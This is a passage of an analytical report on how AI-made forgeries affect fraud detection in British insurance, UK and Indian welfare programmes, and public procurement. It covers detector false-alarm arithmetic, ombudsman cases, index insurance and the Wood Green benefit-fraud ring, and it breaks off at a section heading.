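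The travel insurance figures look more like what easier forgery would produce. Detected cases rose by 85 percent to 4,500 in 2025, but their value rose by only 16 percent to £8.6 million, so the average fell from about £3,000 to £1,900. Easier forgery makes smaller false claims worthwhile, as the AI-made expense receipts also suggested. But property insurance showed a similar pattern in 2019, when cases rose by 30 percent and value by 8 percent, according to Claims Magazine (2020). Generative AI did not cause that, and the 2025 travel figures could also come from one or two insurers checking small claims more closely.

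### Limits of the series

The ABI counts detected fraud, which may not track the actual amount of fraud. It does not report how many false claims involved AI. Its series also ends too early to show the effect of photorealistic image tools, which Debevoise says arrived in the last few months before January 2026. The 2026 figures will be the first to cover a full year in which these tools were available.

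A flat count could also result from enforcement congestion. Random checks would distinguish this from a stable level of fraud. Suppose the industry investigated 2,000 randomly chosen claims a year at £200 each. If 1 percent were forged, it would expect to find about 20, and would usually find between 11 and 29. If 2 percent were forged, it would expect to find about 40, so the checks would usually reveal a doubling of forgery. They would cost £400,000 a year, less than a five-hundredth of what insurers were spending to combat fraud in 2018.

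### Insurers' reports of AI-made images

Individual insurers say that AI-made evidence is increasing, but they publish examples rather than counts. Aviva describes a growing number of claims with AI-generated images or manipulated documents, mostly in motor insurance, where they are used to fabricate accident scenes and damage. It detected a record 18,400 suspect claims worth £233 million in 2025, but the total included Direct Line, a competitor Aviva had bought, for the first time, so the record is weak evidence of a trend.

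Allianz UK (2026) describes two such claims. In one, fraudsters copied a picture of a van from its owner's business page on social media, used AI to add a crack to the bumper and claimed about £1,000 in the owner's name, with a false repair invoice. Investigators found the original picture online. In the other, a claimant wanted £80,000 for a flooded kitchen. The repair invoices turned out to be fake, and the house had already needed major renovation. Further analysis of the photograph then revealed ripples that did not fit and reflections that did not match the cupboards. In both cases, evidence other than the picture's appearance led investigators to doubt the claim or helped them disprove it. A forger whose source picture is not online and whose invoice is plausible would be harder to catch.

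Auto Express reported that Allianz had found a rise in doctored images of as much as 300 percent in a year across the industry. It also reported that the number had trebled, which would be a rise of 200 percent. Neither figure is much use without the number of cases at the start, because a rise from 10 to 40 and a rise from 10,000 to 40,000 are both 300 percent.

Zurich detected a record £109.3 million of fraud in the year to September 2026, according to Simms (2026) in *Zurich detects record £109.3m of fraudulent claims*. Its head of claims fraud, Scott Clayton, listed AI-generated evidence among the tactics used, along with staged accidents and the sale of fake policies. Casualty claims made up £61.6 million, more than half of the total.

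Fraud trends at individual insurers can differ greatly from the national trend and from one another. Rosanes reports in *UK brokers are not prepared for an AI fraud crisis* that Admiral's detected fraud rose by 71 percent in 2024, from £51 million to £87 million, while the national total rose by 2 percent. Aviva says fraudsters are moving from staged collisions to exaggerated claims, but Allianz UK found 84 percent more staged accidents in 2024. Fraudsters may have moved from one insurer to the other, or each insurer may have become better at detecting a different kind of fraud.

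### Willingness to edit a photograph

Surveys might detect a change in attitudes before it appears in claims data. Verisk's *State of Insurance Fraud Study* (2026) asked 1,000 American adults and 300 managers at insurance companies about altered photographs and documents. Verisk sells fraud detection to insurers, and its respondents were not British, but its questions are close to those relevant here.

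Thirty-six percent of the consumers said they were at least somewhat likely to make a small edit to strengthen a claim, even against the insurer's rules. The share was 55 percent in Generation Z, the youngest group, and 12 percent among baby boomers. A small edit may only mean brightening a dark picture, which 52 percent thought acceptable. Only 15 percent accepted editing a picture to exaggerate damage, and 13 percent accepted creating a picture of damage that never happened. People also don't always do what they say they would, so even 13 percent is not an estimate of how many would forge.

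The answers about other people matter more for tipping. Of the respondents, 29 percent said people use AI to manipulate documents for insurance claims more than half the time, which is almost certainly a large overestimate. Even a mistaken belief that fraud is common can weaken moral discomfort about it. Karl Parr, a claims director at the insurer Axa, fears this effect in Britain, as Hughes (2026) reports in *Axa’s Parr warns AI-assisted claims risk normalising fraud*.

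Verisk also found that 41 percent knew somebody who had used AI to alter or create a picture or document for financial gain, whether in an insurance claim, a return or an online sale. This doesn't show that cheating is widespread, because many people can know the same cheat. If everyone knew exactly what each of their 150 acquaintances had done, and cheats were spread evenly, a cheating rate of only 0.35 percent would be enough for 41 percent to know a cheat. The true rate must be higher, because most cheats don't tell all their acquaintances, but the survey doesn't show how much higher. The figure does show that news of the method travels widely, which is one of the conditions for cheating to spread.

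### The arithmetic of detectors

Software that flags suspicious images produces many false alarms when forgery is rare. Suppose an insurer receives 10,000 claims, of which 1 percent are forged, and its tool catches 90 percent of forgeries and wrongly flags 5 percent of honest claims. It flags 90 of the 100 forgeries and 495 of the 9,900 honest claims, so only about 15 percent of the 585 flagged claims are forged.

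If s is the share of claims that are forged, t the share of forgeries that the tool catches and w the share of honest claims it wrongly flags, the share of flags that are right is

ts / (ts + w(1 − s)).

This share rises with s, so the same tool becomes more trustworthy as forgery spreads, but it also produces more flags. The last column of the table shows a forger's chance of being caught if the insurer can investigate only 500 flags, chosen at random, and each investigation establishes the truth.

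| Forged claims out of 10,000 | Forgeries flagged | Honest claims flagged | Share of flags that are right | Forger's chance of being caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 500 | 2% | 88% |
| 100 | 90 | 495 | 15% | 77% |
| 300 | 270 | 485 | 36% | 60% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 450 | 67% | 33% |
| 2,000 | 1,800 | 400 | 82% | 20% |

When the share of forgeries rises from 1 to 10 percent, investigators find 333 forgeries with the same work that used to find 77. A forger's risk of being caught still falls by more than half, an effect called enforcement congestion. The insurer would announce that it had caught a record amount of fraud, more than four times as much as before, although forgery had risen tenfold.

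More reliable flags also make it worthwhile to investigate smaller claims. If an investigation costs £200 and 15 percent of flags are correct, it pays for itself only on claims above about £1,300. If 67 percent are correct, that threshold falls to about £300. While forgery is rare, an insurer that counts only the money each check recovers will not investigate small claims, just as the online shop pays every refund.

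Reducing false alarms helps more than raising the catch rate. If the tool caught every forgery at a prevalence of 1 percent, 17 percent of its flags would be correct instead of 15 percent. If it kept its 90 percent catch rate but wrongly flagged only 1 percent of honest claims, 48 percent of its flags would be correct, and investigators would have to check 189 flags instead of 585.

### Tested accuracy

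The accuracy assumed in this example is higher than people achieve, and probably higher than software achieves too. If 1 percent of claims were forged with the strongest generator that Tan and colleagues tested, reviewers as accurate as their volunteers would flag 3,593 of 10,000 claims. Of those flagged claims, 1.3 percent would be forged, compared with 1 percent if claims were picked at random.

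Software that detects fakes does well on the kinds it was trained on and worse on new ones. *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, a 2025 paper by Nuria Chandra and colleagues, tested detectors on fakes that circulated online in 2024. Openly available image detectors scored 45 percent lower on a standard measure of accuracy than they had in earlier tests. Commercial detectors did better but did not match human forensic analysts. Most of the images were not insurance photographs, and insurers may also receive photographs as compressed files or screenshots, so an insurer would need to test its detector on its own claims.

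Insurers' confidence in their ability to detect forgeries cannot replace such a test. In Verisk's survey, 58 percent of the managers were very confident that their company could detect edits to real photographs, and 32 percent were very confident that it could detect deepfakes. Yet 66 percent believed that this kind of fraud goes undetected often or very often. When asked about the main difficulties, 38 percent said that the tools miss too much, and 35 percent said that they raise too many false alarms.

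### Refusing a claim

In Britain, a flag justifies investigating a claim but not refusing it. The Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates insurers, requires them to handle claims promptly and fairly and not to reject them unreasonably. An insurer that alleges fraud has to prove that it is more likely than not. When 1 percent of claims are forged, a flag from the example tool falls well short of that standard. When 10 percent are forged, two flags in three are right, but an insurer that relied on flags alone would still refuse 450 honest people. An honest claimant has a 5 percent chance of being wrongly flagged, however common forgery becomes.

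Suspicion of AI already seems to be hurting some honest claimants. Sarah Durkin, who directs investigations at the claims firm Woodgate & Clark, worries that people are dismissing genuine footage as fake (O'Hanlon, 2026, *Woodgate & Clark's Durkin worries as genuine claim footage is being chalked off as AI*). In Verisk's survey, 36 percent of consumers feared that an insurer might deny a legitimate claim because it had wrongly flagged the documents.

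A customer whose claim is refused can complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes with financial firms free of charge. In the service's case *DRN 5976515*, Zurich treated a claim as fraudulent after a question about a valuation letter. The letter's writer later explained that they had changed the figure themselves, from £1,280 to £1,200. Zurich did not change its decision, and the ombudsman's investigator, who gives the first opinion in a dispute, found that it had acted reasonably. An accusation of fraud can harm an honest person far more than losing the claim would. In *DRN 5824761*, another customer complained that such an allegation could damage their career and security clearance, and that Zurich would not say whether it had sent their details to a fraud database.

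Under the Insurance Act 2015, a British insurer does not have to pay any of a fraudulent claim and may cancel the policy. This is a heavier penalty for exaggerating a real loss than in many American cases, where the insurer may still pay the undisputed part. Suppose a customer loses £5,000 of property and claims £6,000. The customer gains £1,000 if the lie succeeds and loses £5,000 if it is caught, so even if forging evidence is free, lying loses money on average once the chance of getting caught exceeds one in six. Exaggeration was still the most common kind of detected claims fraud in 2025, with 26,900 cases, perhaps because few customers expect to be caught or know the rule. The rule deters invented claims much less, because the customer has no genuine claim to lose.

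The rule that lets insurers refuse fraudulent claims does not cover a valid claim supported by a lie. In *Versloot Dredging v HDI Gerling* (2016), water had flooded a ship's engine room, and the owner's manager falsely told the insurers that the crew had reported hearing the bilge alarm and ignoring it. The Supreme Court decided that the insurers still had to pay, because the policy covered the damage whether or not the story was true. A customer who really lost a £1,000 watch and used software to recreate the receipt may therefore still be entitled to the money.

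### Shared claims records

Insurers can compare a new claim with what other companies know about the people involved. At Zurich, a claims handler enters the details, and software looks up the people, addresses, businesses and solicitors connected with the claim. It displays other claims and policies linked to them and rates how likely fraud is. The handler uses the rating to decide whether to refer the claim to investigators, and a low rating speeds up payment. Choosing which claims to investigate is the use of the software that the detector arithmetic allows.

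British insurers keep an Insurance Fraud Register of people who have lied in a claim or an application. Which?, a consumer organisation, says that insurers consult it whenever someone applies for cover. Being listed can make insurance expensive or unobtainable for years, so the register raises the penalty for lying even if the police never get involved. A wrongful entry can do the same harm to an honest customer, who may not know they are listed.

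Shared records work well for finding repeated fraud, such as the same van appearing in two claims or one solicitor being behind fifty, but they are nearly useless against a customer with a clean history who forges evidence once. Opportunists made up 63,000 of the 72,600 cases detected in 2022, about 87 percent, and they are the people most likely to be tempted by a free image tool. In Verisk's American survey, only 27 percent of insurance managers thought the industry shared data on suspicious images well.

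### Pictures, crash data and inspection

An insurer can require customers to photograph the damage inside its own app, which opens the camera, records the time and place, and rejects stored files. This would have stopped the claim for the van, because the fraudsters had a picture but no van. The owner of the dry kitchen could still have cheated, with more effort, by photographing a screen showing a flood or feeding the app a prepared image instead of the camera's. The app also cannot show when or how real damage happened. Digitally signed recordings, which courts may increasingly see, have the same limit. Customers without a suitable phone need another way to claim.

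Cars can provide evidence that the claimant did not create. The European Union has required event data recorders in all new cars since July 2024, and many cars on British roads have them. They store speed, braking and the force of the impact for a few seconds around a crash. If a car's recorder shows no impact, a picture of a badly crushed door is much less convincing. But the recorders save data only when a car's speed changes by about 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds, so a scrape in a car park leaves no record. The EU rules reserve the data for authorities studying accidents, so an insurer would normally need the owner's consent. Drivers with a "black box" policy have already agreed to let a device send such data to their insurer, usually in return for a lower premium.

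Inspecting a car in person exposes any damage forged in a picture. Inspecting every car would be expensive and would delay honest claimants, but an insurer could inspect a random few percent and those that its software flags. An insurer could also pay a garage to mend a cracked bumper instead of paying the customer, so that the owner of an undamaged car gains nothing by faking a crack. This works like making buyers return broken goods, and it fails when the garage takes part in the fraud. Aviva reports that a small number of loss assessors, whom customers hire to handle their claims, inflate repair costs and contents values.

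### Index cover and basis risk

Index insurance, also called parametric insurance, does not require evidence from the claimant. The policy pays a fixed sum when a measurement from an independent source passes an agreed value, regardless of how much the customer lost. A traveller might receive £100 when airline data show a delay of more than two hours. The British company FloodFlash has sold businesses flood cover that pays when a sensor on the building records a certain depth of water. The £80,000 kitchen claim could have succeeded under such a policy only if someone had tampered with the sensor.

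Because the index-based payment does not depend on the customer's loss, it can be too low or too high. The gap between the two is called basis risk. Suppose a policy pays £30,000 when water reaches 20 centimetres. A shop with 18 centimetres of water and £25,000 of damage gets nothing, while its neighbour with 22 centimetres and £10,000 of damage gets the full £30,000. The first shop is in the same position as an honest claimant whom an insurer wrongly refused, even though no one has lied or made a mistake.

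In 2024 the World Bank arranged a $150 million catastrophe bond for Jamaica that pays according to a hurricane's position and central air pressure, so no one has to photograph the damage. Investors put up the money and lose it to Jamaica if a storm is intense enough. Hurricane Beryl passed along the south coast in July 2024 and damaged homes and farms, but the bond paid nothing because the pressure did not fall low enough in the specified areas. When Hurricane Melissa struck in October 2025 with far lower pressure, Jamaica received the full $150 million within weeks.

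An index can also fail because the model behind it is wrong. Malawi bought drought cover for the 2015–16 season from African Risk Capacity, an insurer set up by the African Union. Millions of people needed food aid, but the model at first indicated no payment, partly because it assumed farmers had planted a slower-growing maize than many of them had. After reviewing the assumption, the insurer paid about $8 million, many months after the harvest failed. Such a correction is fairer than no payment, but it brings back the negotiation and disputed evidence that the index was supposed to replace.

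Index cover suits losses that closely track something a neutral party measures, such as a flood, a storm or a late flight. Customers can also keep basis risk small by insuring only part of their loss this way and claiming the rest in the usual way, with fewer documents involved. But no instrument measures whether a watch was stolen or how badly a neck hurts, and the most expensive frauds detected in Britain mostly involve injuries and vehicles.

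## Welfare benefits in the United Kingdom and India

British insurers know only how much fraud they catch. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays most British benefits, checks a random sample of claims every year, so it can also estimate how much it misses.

About four-fifths of the estimated fraud is in Universal Credit, a monthly payment to people who are out of work or on low incomes. It cost £79.2 billion in 2025–26. The payment depends on who is in the household and on its earnings, savings and rent, and claimants tell the DWP many of these facts.

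### How reviewers estimate fraud

For the 2025–26 estimates, reviewers examined 3,998 Universal Credit claims, about one in every 1,400, according to the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) *Background Information and Methodology Note* (2026). For each claim, they reviewed the government's existing records, interviewed the claimant, usually by telephone, and asked for evidence, including statements for every bank account. If the payment was wrong, they recorded the amount and the reason. The DWP then applied the share of money wrongly paid in the sample to its total spending on the benefit.

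Unlike detected fraud, an estimate from a random sample of claims doesn't rise just because investigators work harder. According to the National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025), the DWP's estimated savings from counter-fraud work rose from £1.35 billion in 2023–24 to £2.0 billion in 2024–25. Over the same period, the sample-based estimate of overpayments fell from 3.6 to 3.3 percent of all benefit spending. Someone looking only at the savings might have concluded that fraud was growing.

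Reviewers can classify an overpayment as fraud if they merely suspect intent, a far lower standard than a court would require. They also count the whole payment as fraud if a claimant stops responding or doesn't send the evidence. Some of these people are entitled to the money. When the DWP stopped counting those who later claimed again and proved they were entitled, its estimate of Universal Credit fraud for 2024–25 fell by £130 million.

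Other choices make the estimate too low. Reviewers can't see cash earnings that never reach a bank account, and they don't check the extra amount that about two million households receive because of illness or disability. The estimate also leaves out advances, which are loans to new claimants. The DWP estimates fraud and error on these loans at £20 million to £90 million a year.

Easier forgery could also weaken the reviews, because claimants supply the bank statements. Someone who sends a forged statement or leaves out an account could pass as honest. The DWP believes a fraudulent claimant would find it very difficult to get through a long interview and prove every circumstance without raising suspicion. That may be right, but the lending professionals in the trial by Ren and colleagues missed every alteration in files whose details were consistent with each other.

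### Universal Credit since 2018

The Universal Credit overpayments in the table include honest mistakes by claimants and officials as well as fraud. Fraud was 7.6 percent of spending in 2019–20 and 6.8 percent in 2025–26, about four-fifths of overpayments in both years.

| Year | Overpayments as a share of spending | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 2018–19 | 8.7% | – |
| 2019–20 | 9.4% | £1.7bn |
| 2020–21 | 14.5% | £5.5bn |
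| 2021–22 | 14.7% | £5.9bn |
| 2022–23 | 12.7% | £5.5bn |
| 2023–24 | 12.4% | £6.4bn |
| 2024–25 | 9.5% | £6.2bn |
| 2025–26 | 8.5% | £6.7bn |

The 2024–25 figures are the revised ones in *Fraud and error in the benefit system* (2026), by the Department for Work and Pensions. The department first put the rate for that year at 9.7 percent. The fall to 8.5 percent could be due to chance, given the sample size. The amount rose while the rate fell because spending on Universal Credit more than quadrupled between 2019–20 and 2025–26, as claimants of the older benefits moved to it.

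The jump in 2020–21 came when the DWP relaxed its checks to pay a large number of new claimants quickly. In March 2020 it eased verification of their identities, households and tenancy agreements, and stopped checking that self-employed claimants had a credible business. The Office for Budget Responsibility, the government's independent forecaster, reports in its *Welfare trends report* (2026) that overpayments in 2020–21 were 25.8 percent of the money paid to people who joined in the year after the change. For existing claimants they were 9.8 percent, only slightly above the 9.4 percent of the year before.

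This pattern looks more like people responding to an opportunity than copying one another's cheating. If they had been copying one another, we would expect fraud to rise among existing claimants too. This test is imperfect, because existing claimants had already passed the old checks and had less to gain from the relaxed ones. Overpayments outside the pandemic group did rise to 11.7 percent in 2022–23, but new claimants joined the non-pandemic group each year, and new claimants usually have higher rates of fraud and error.

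The newcomers' rate had fallen to 8.9 percent by 2025–26, close to the 8.4 percent for everyone else, so there is little sign of hysteresis. However, the DWP did much more than restore its 2019 checks, and cheating might have lasted longer if it had done only that. In 2021 it reviewed about 600,000 of the pandemic claims, closed about 8 percent of them and corrected overpayments on another 4 percent. Over five years it also more than tripled its staff tackling fraud and mistakes, to 15,000.

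Some officials feared that attitudes to fraud had changed permanently. The DWP told Parliament's Public Accounts Committee (2026) that it sometimes felt as though fraud was becoming more acceptable in society. The committee replied that this need not lead to greater losses. The Office for Budget Responsibility has stopped assuming in its forecasts that people's propensity for fraud and error will rise every year. The reviews behind the latest figures ended in October 2025, so they cannot show the effect of the newest image generators.

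### Silence and forged documents

In 2025–26, misreported income accounted for 31 percent of Universal Credit overpayments. Another 24 percent involved who lived in the household, often an undeclared partner, while 16 percent involved savings and 10 percent involved housing costs. Most earnings fraud involved self-employment.

A claimant who doesn't mention a partner or a savings account has nothing to forge. The office can't ask for proof that someone lives alone, because no document proves it. In the notation of the dinner example, the forging cost c of staying silent is almost entirely moral discomfort, which an image generator can't reduce.

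Forged documents matter more for housing costs, which a claimant may support with a tenancy agreement, and for claims made under a stolen or invented identity. The DWP does not publish how much fraud involves a forged document. Overpayments outside the categories of income, household and savings make up 29 percent of the total, or nearly £2 billion a year. Forgery probably accounts for a much smaller share, because that 29 percent includes officials' mistakes and claimants who sent no evidence. Some self-employed people may also support false earnings with false accounts, but they can often just report a low figure.

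The DWP plans to ask claimants to declare their circumstances again at intervals, making it harder to hide a change by not reporting it. A person who never mentioned a partner can say they forgot, but that excuse is much weaker if they recently ticked a box saying they live alone. The new declaration may therefore deter people through both conscience and fear of punishment, although every honest claimant will also have another form to complete.

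### The Wood Green forgery ring

The largest benefit fraud prosecuted in England and Wales relied on forged documents. Between October 2016 and May 2021, a group of Bulgarian nationals in London submitted thousands of false Universal Credit claims worth more than £50 million. The Crown Prosecution Service's *Members of Britain's biggest benefit fraud gang convicted* lists false tenancy agreements, payslips and letters from landlords, employers and doctors. The claims used the names of real people or stolen identities. When the DWP asked for photographs of claimants at their front doors, the gang faked them in Photoshop, according to the Jersey Evening Post.

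Two of the leaders started out as interpreters who helped Bulgarian clients find jobs, rent homes and register with a doctor. According to the Judiciary of England and Wales' *R v Ali and others Sentencing Remarks* (2024), they soon noticed that the DWP's checks were "extremely lax" and began fabricating documents for clients' claims. A prosecutor told the BBC that Gyunesh Ali taught the others how to operate, and that Galina Nikolova then copied the scheme on a larger scale (BBC's *Hundreds of phones and bags of cash*).

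When the DWP rejected a claim, the group resubmitted it until it succeeded. Cheaper forgery makes this tactic much more attractive. Suppose one set of false documents in ten gets through. Cutting the cost of each set from £200 to £2 would then cut the average cost of a successful claim from £2,000 to £20. Some residents of the Bulgarian city of Sliven were receiving up to £2,500 a month from Britain, so a forger could recover even the higher cost within a month. A check that rejects nine fakes in ten offers little protection if forgers can keep trying without penalty.

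Accounts differ on what exposed the ring. The prosecutor credited investigators who spotted many claims with the same address or mobile phone number. The Telegraph's *Bulgarians behind UK’s biggest benefits fraud ‘systematically plundered’ welfare system* credits a policeman in Sliven, who noticed criminals living extravagantly and alerted the British authorities. Eurojust, the European Union's agency for cooperation between prosecutors, also says in *Five criminals behind multi-million pound benefit fraud convicted in the United Kingdom* (2024) that the money coming back to Bulgaria raised the alarm there. The judge criticised the DWP for failing to notice the repeated names, addresses and telephone numbers. Both accounts could be true if the Bulgarian tip came first and the patterns then helped investigators build the case.

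Neither account credits anyone who examined the documents. Police arrested the five in May 2021 and found hundreds of ready-made "claim packs". All five pleaded guilty, and in 2024 the court sentenced them to more than 25 years in prison in total.

An image generator would have made the tenancy agreements and payslips cheaper to forge, but the ring would still have needed addresses, telephone numbers and bank accounts. Comparing these details across claims works better than examining the documents but, like insurers' shared records, does little against people who cheat once. The ring took about £11 million a year, less than 1 percent of what the DWP overpaid in Universal Credit in 2019–20. The Sliven policeman believes the true amount was hundreds of millions of pounds higher, but most of the fraud still came from ordinary claimants.

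### Employers' payroll data

British employers report every wage payment to the tax authority, normally by payday. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses these reports to calculate each month's Universal Credit, so, as with tax returns, a forged payslip showing a lower wage would gain an employee nothing. The DWP described this wage data to the Public Accounts Committee as a "gold standard". The Office for Budget Responsibility agrees that it has reduced the scope for overpaying employees.

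Self-employed people still report their own income every month, and in 2020–21 overpayments were 32.5 percent of what they received. The Danish tax audits found the same pattern.

The payroll feed was already running while the London ring was submitting false payslips. Software that looks for undeclared wages may not flag a payslip from an employer that has reported nothing. The missing record can suggest that the payslip is false, but only if somebody compares the claim with the payroll data.

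Accurate data can also produce unfair payments for claimants who have done nothing wrong. When a payday falls on a weekend, many employers pay their staff early, so two monthly wages can fall in one Universal Credit assessment period and none in the next. Four working mothers whose benefits swung widely for this reason took the DWP to court. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that it had been irrational for the government not to provide for such cases, and the government changed the rules later that year.

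### Bank data

Payroll data doesn't reveal savings. The Public Authorities (Fraud, Error and Recovery) Act 2025 allows the DWP to send a bank an Eligibility Verification Notice, which requires the bank to search for accounts that show signs of an incorrect payment. One sign is savings above £16,000, the level at which a household normally loses Universal Credit. Another is spending abroad for longer than the rules allow. The UK government says the DWP will not have access to people's accounts or see how they spend their money.

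The Act became law in December 2025. The *Public Authorities (Fraud, Error and Recovery) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 1) Regulations* (2025) brought the bank checks into force two months later, along with a requirement for independent review. After a public consultation, the minister Andrew Western announced on 14 May 2026 that the government had published the final code of practice (Western (2026), in *Public Authorities (Fraud, Error and Recovery) Act 2025*). The Child Poverty Action Group, a charity that advises on benefits, noted that this allowed the DWP to start using the power (CPAG). The law firm Hogan Lovells reported that the DWP had promised "test and learn" periods and that some detailed regulations were still to come (Hogan Lovells' *Banks’ and EMIs’ new information and account direct deduction obligations*).

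Before the Act passed, the government expected all its benefit measures to save £1.5 billion by 2029–30, before deducting costs. Undeclared savings account for about £1.1 billion of Universal Credit overpayments in a single year, so the government was assuming that the checks would catch only part of them. Bank checks will also do little to find undeclared partners or cash earnings.

Critics object that banks will search the accounts of millions of people who are not suspected of wrongdoing. People who don't claim benefits face no such search, even if they are evading tax. The government replies that banks will return only limited information about accounts that match. This keeps details of spending private, but banks will still have to identify which customers claim benefits and report some of them to the state.

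False matches are a more practical problem. A claimant may look after a parent's money in their own account, or have injury compensation that the rules ignore for a time. Suppose banks search the accounts of 100,000 claimants, of whom 2,000 are hiding savings, and find 1,800 of them. If 1 percent of the 98,000 honest claimants have money that the rules allow, the banks will report another 980 people, and about one match in three will be false. The government has promised that an official will look at each case before any decision about a person's benefit, so the harm depends on how quickly and carefully officials check the matches.

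Experience with another tool suggests that such errors affect some groups more than others. Since 2022 the DWP has used a machine-learning model to pick out risky requests for Universal Credit advances, which caseworkers then review. The model was about three times as good at finding fraud risk as random selection, but the DWP's own analysis indicated that it referred too many older people and too many non-British citizens for review. The department could test for only one of the nine characteristics that equality law protects, because it lacked data on the rest.

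### Fingerprints and food rations in Jharkhand

The best evidence on how stricter proof requirements harm honest claimants comes from India. The Public Distribution System, the country's largest welfare programme, sells heavily subsidised grain to poor households through local ration shops. Some of the grain never reaches them, often because the shop's dealer sells it elsewhere at the market price. This loss is called leakage.

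In 2016 the state of Jharkhand began to require customers to prove their identity with a fingerprint, which a machine in the shop compared with Aadhaar, India's national biometric database. Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar worked with the state on an experiment covering 132 sub-districts with about 15 million beneficiaries. Shops in 87 sub-districts, chosen at random, introduced the fingerprint check early, while those in the other 45 continued as before. Later differences between the two groups can therefore be attributed to the check.

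The fingerprint check alone did not reduce leakage, and it made collecting rations slightly more troublesome for the average household. The little under a quarter of households that had not linked an Aadhaar number to their ration card beforehand lost about 10 percent of the value of their rations.

The check did so little against leakage because a fingerprint shows that a member of the family came to the shop, but not how much grain the dealer handed over. If dealers were giving real customers less than they were due, verifying the customers could not stop the theft. In the notation of the dinner example, the machine raised h, the honest claimant's cost of producing proof, and left the cheat's opportunity almost unchanged.

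In mid-2017 the state began to use the machines' records to decide how much grain to send each shop. If a dealer had received 1,000 kilograms and recorded sales of 800, the state assumed that the other 200 were still in the shop and sent only 800 for the next month. A dealer who had stolen the 200 kilograms could no longer do so every month without running short. But a dealer who had already sold the missing grain could not make up the difference, and customers went without.

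This change coincided with large falls in both leakage and rations. For every 100 rupees less that the state spent on grain, beneficiaries lost about 34 rupees in the areas that had introduced the machines early and about 22 rupees in the others, and the rest came from reduced leakage. Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2025) report in *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* that between 1.5 and 2 million legitimate beneficiaries lost access to their rations at some point during the reforms.

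In Ideas for India's *Balancing corruption and exclusion*, Jean Drèze and colleagues objected that the researchers' summaries of an earlier version of these results gave the impression of experimental evidence that fingerprint checks had reduced leakage, when the study had found none. They were right about the experiment. Leakage fell after the state changed its deliveries everywhere at about the same time, which left no comparison group. The fall was large and sudden enough that the new deliveries very probably caused it, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that fingerprint checks alone did not reduce leakage.

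The harm to honest households also depended on the state's decisions. The state could have started each dealer's account from zero instead of assuming that the missing grain was still in the shop, and it could have linked every household's Aadhaar number before requiring fingerprints.

### When less paperwork helps honest claimants

Britain's State Pension works well with little evidence from claimants. It depends mainly on age and National Insurance contributions, which the government already has on record. In 2025–26 the DWP overpaid only 0.2 percent of it, according to the National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026). Comparing it with other benefits overstates the advantage of records over claimants' documents, because age is much easier to establish than whether two people live as a couple. Universal Credit could approach the pension's rate only by taking less account of people's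 circumstances, which would mean paying some people more than they need and others less. The head of the National Audit Office concluded that a rate of fraud and error below 1 percent across benefits is unfeasible under the present system.

Even the State Pension underpays some honest people, because official records can be wrong. Gaps in contribution records are the largest cause of underpayment. Many of these gaps affect parents, who should have received protection for the years they spent bringing up children between 1978 and 2010. When nobody recorded those years, the parents' pensions were too low, and they may not have known there was anything to correct. People who supply their own evidence at least know what the office has been told. An office that relies on automatic records needs to show people what it holds about them and make mistakes easy to challenge.

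The same records could also help identify people who receive too little. Across all benefits, claimants missed out on about £3.7 billion in 2025–26 because of their own errors or omissions. About one in five people on Disability Living Allowance received less than they could have, mostly because they had not reported that their condition had worsened. Such a change may not be recorded in any database, so better data sharing would not catch every case. But the National Audit Office criticises the DWP for blaming claimants who fail to declare income from other benefits, when the DWP's own systems show what it is paying them. These cases accounted for £62 million of overpayments in the benefits measured that year. If the systems were connected, these claimants would not have to prove anything.

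A new check does the most harm when a failed match stops payment at once. Suppose an office pays 1,000 claimants £400 a month and 30 of them are cheating. A check catches 18 of the cheats and wrongly fails 2 percent of the 970 honest claimants, or about 19. If payment ends whenever the check fails, the office saves £7,200 a month and withholds £7,600 from people entitled to it. If the office keeps paying while an official spends a month investigating the 37 cases, it pays the 18 cheats for one more month and the honest claimants lose nothing.

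The families in Jharkhand whose fingerprint checks failed needed the grain that month. A second way to prove identity, such as a code sent to a phone or a neighbour who vouches for the customer, would have let some of them collect it. Every alternative also gives cheats another way to claim, but an office can record who uses it and check a random sample of those cases afterwards.

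## Public procurement: bids, certificates and proof of finished work

A public buyer, such as a ministry or a council, deals with a few firms that compete for the same contract and often return for the next one, whereas a welfare office pays millions of people it will never meet. In December 2024 the roads authority of Małopolska, a province in southern Poland, invited bids in 33 lots to maintain its roads until 2028. Firms seeking such work supply evidence when they bid, when they prove that they are qualified and insured, and when they ask for payment.

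### The bid

For one lot, the authority chose the construction firm Exdrog, which bid the lowest price, 15.5 million zloty (€3.66 million). European buyers must ask a bidder to justify a price that looks too low to cover the work, and Exdrog sent a 280-page explanation. Rivals found that it relied on tax rulings that had never been issued, according to Notes from Poland's *Firm excluded from Polish road tender after submitting AI-generated bid* (2025).

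Mika, one of those rivals, complained to Krajowa Izba Odwoławcza (2025), the appeal chamber for Polish public contracts, which ordered the authority to exclude Exdrog. The chamber's spokeswoman said that the firm had used AI without checking the results and so misled the authority by oversight. Exdrog's chief executive replied that the ruling did not mention AI and that the real reason was the low price. The chamber's order cites both the firm's exclusion and an abnormally low price as grounds.

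A firm that uses AI to describe its real lorries and experience has forged nothing. The harm is that buyers can no longer learn much about a firm from a well-written bid, just as employers on Freelancer.com could no longer learn much about a worker from a well-written proposal. A forger can use the same software to invent a letter from a satisfied client or a picture of a bridge the firm never built. Exdrog's tax rulings were false, but the chamber did not treat them as forgery.

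Similar mistakes turn up in American disputes over public contracts. *Gen-AI Misuse in Procurement Litigation*, from the law firm Burr & Forman, counted at least 20 decisions from 2025 with signs of careless or deliberate AI use, and none from earlier years. Only two led to sanctions. The count covers errors in legal filings, so it does not measure how many bids were forged.

AI also makes bids easier to write, so firms can bid for contracts they would once have skipped. If a buyer receives 30 bids instead of 6, an official with 40 hours to read them has 80 minutes for each instead of nearly seven hours. A rise in bids doesn't by itself show that forgery has increased, but a hurried official will miss more of it. The buyer can limit the damage by ranking the bids first and verifying only the winner's evidence. Verification then takes about the same work however many firms bid, whereas a claims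 office has to consider forgery in every claim it might pay.

A buyer can check a bidder's reference with the former client, who knows whether it is true, by phoning a number the buyer has looked up itself. It can also search the published notices of earlier public contracts, but these don't cover work for private customers.

### Certificates and registers

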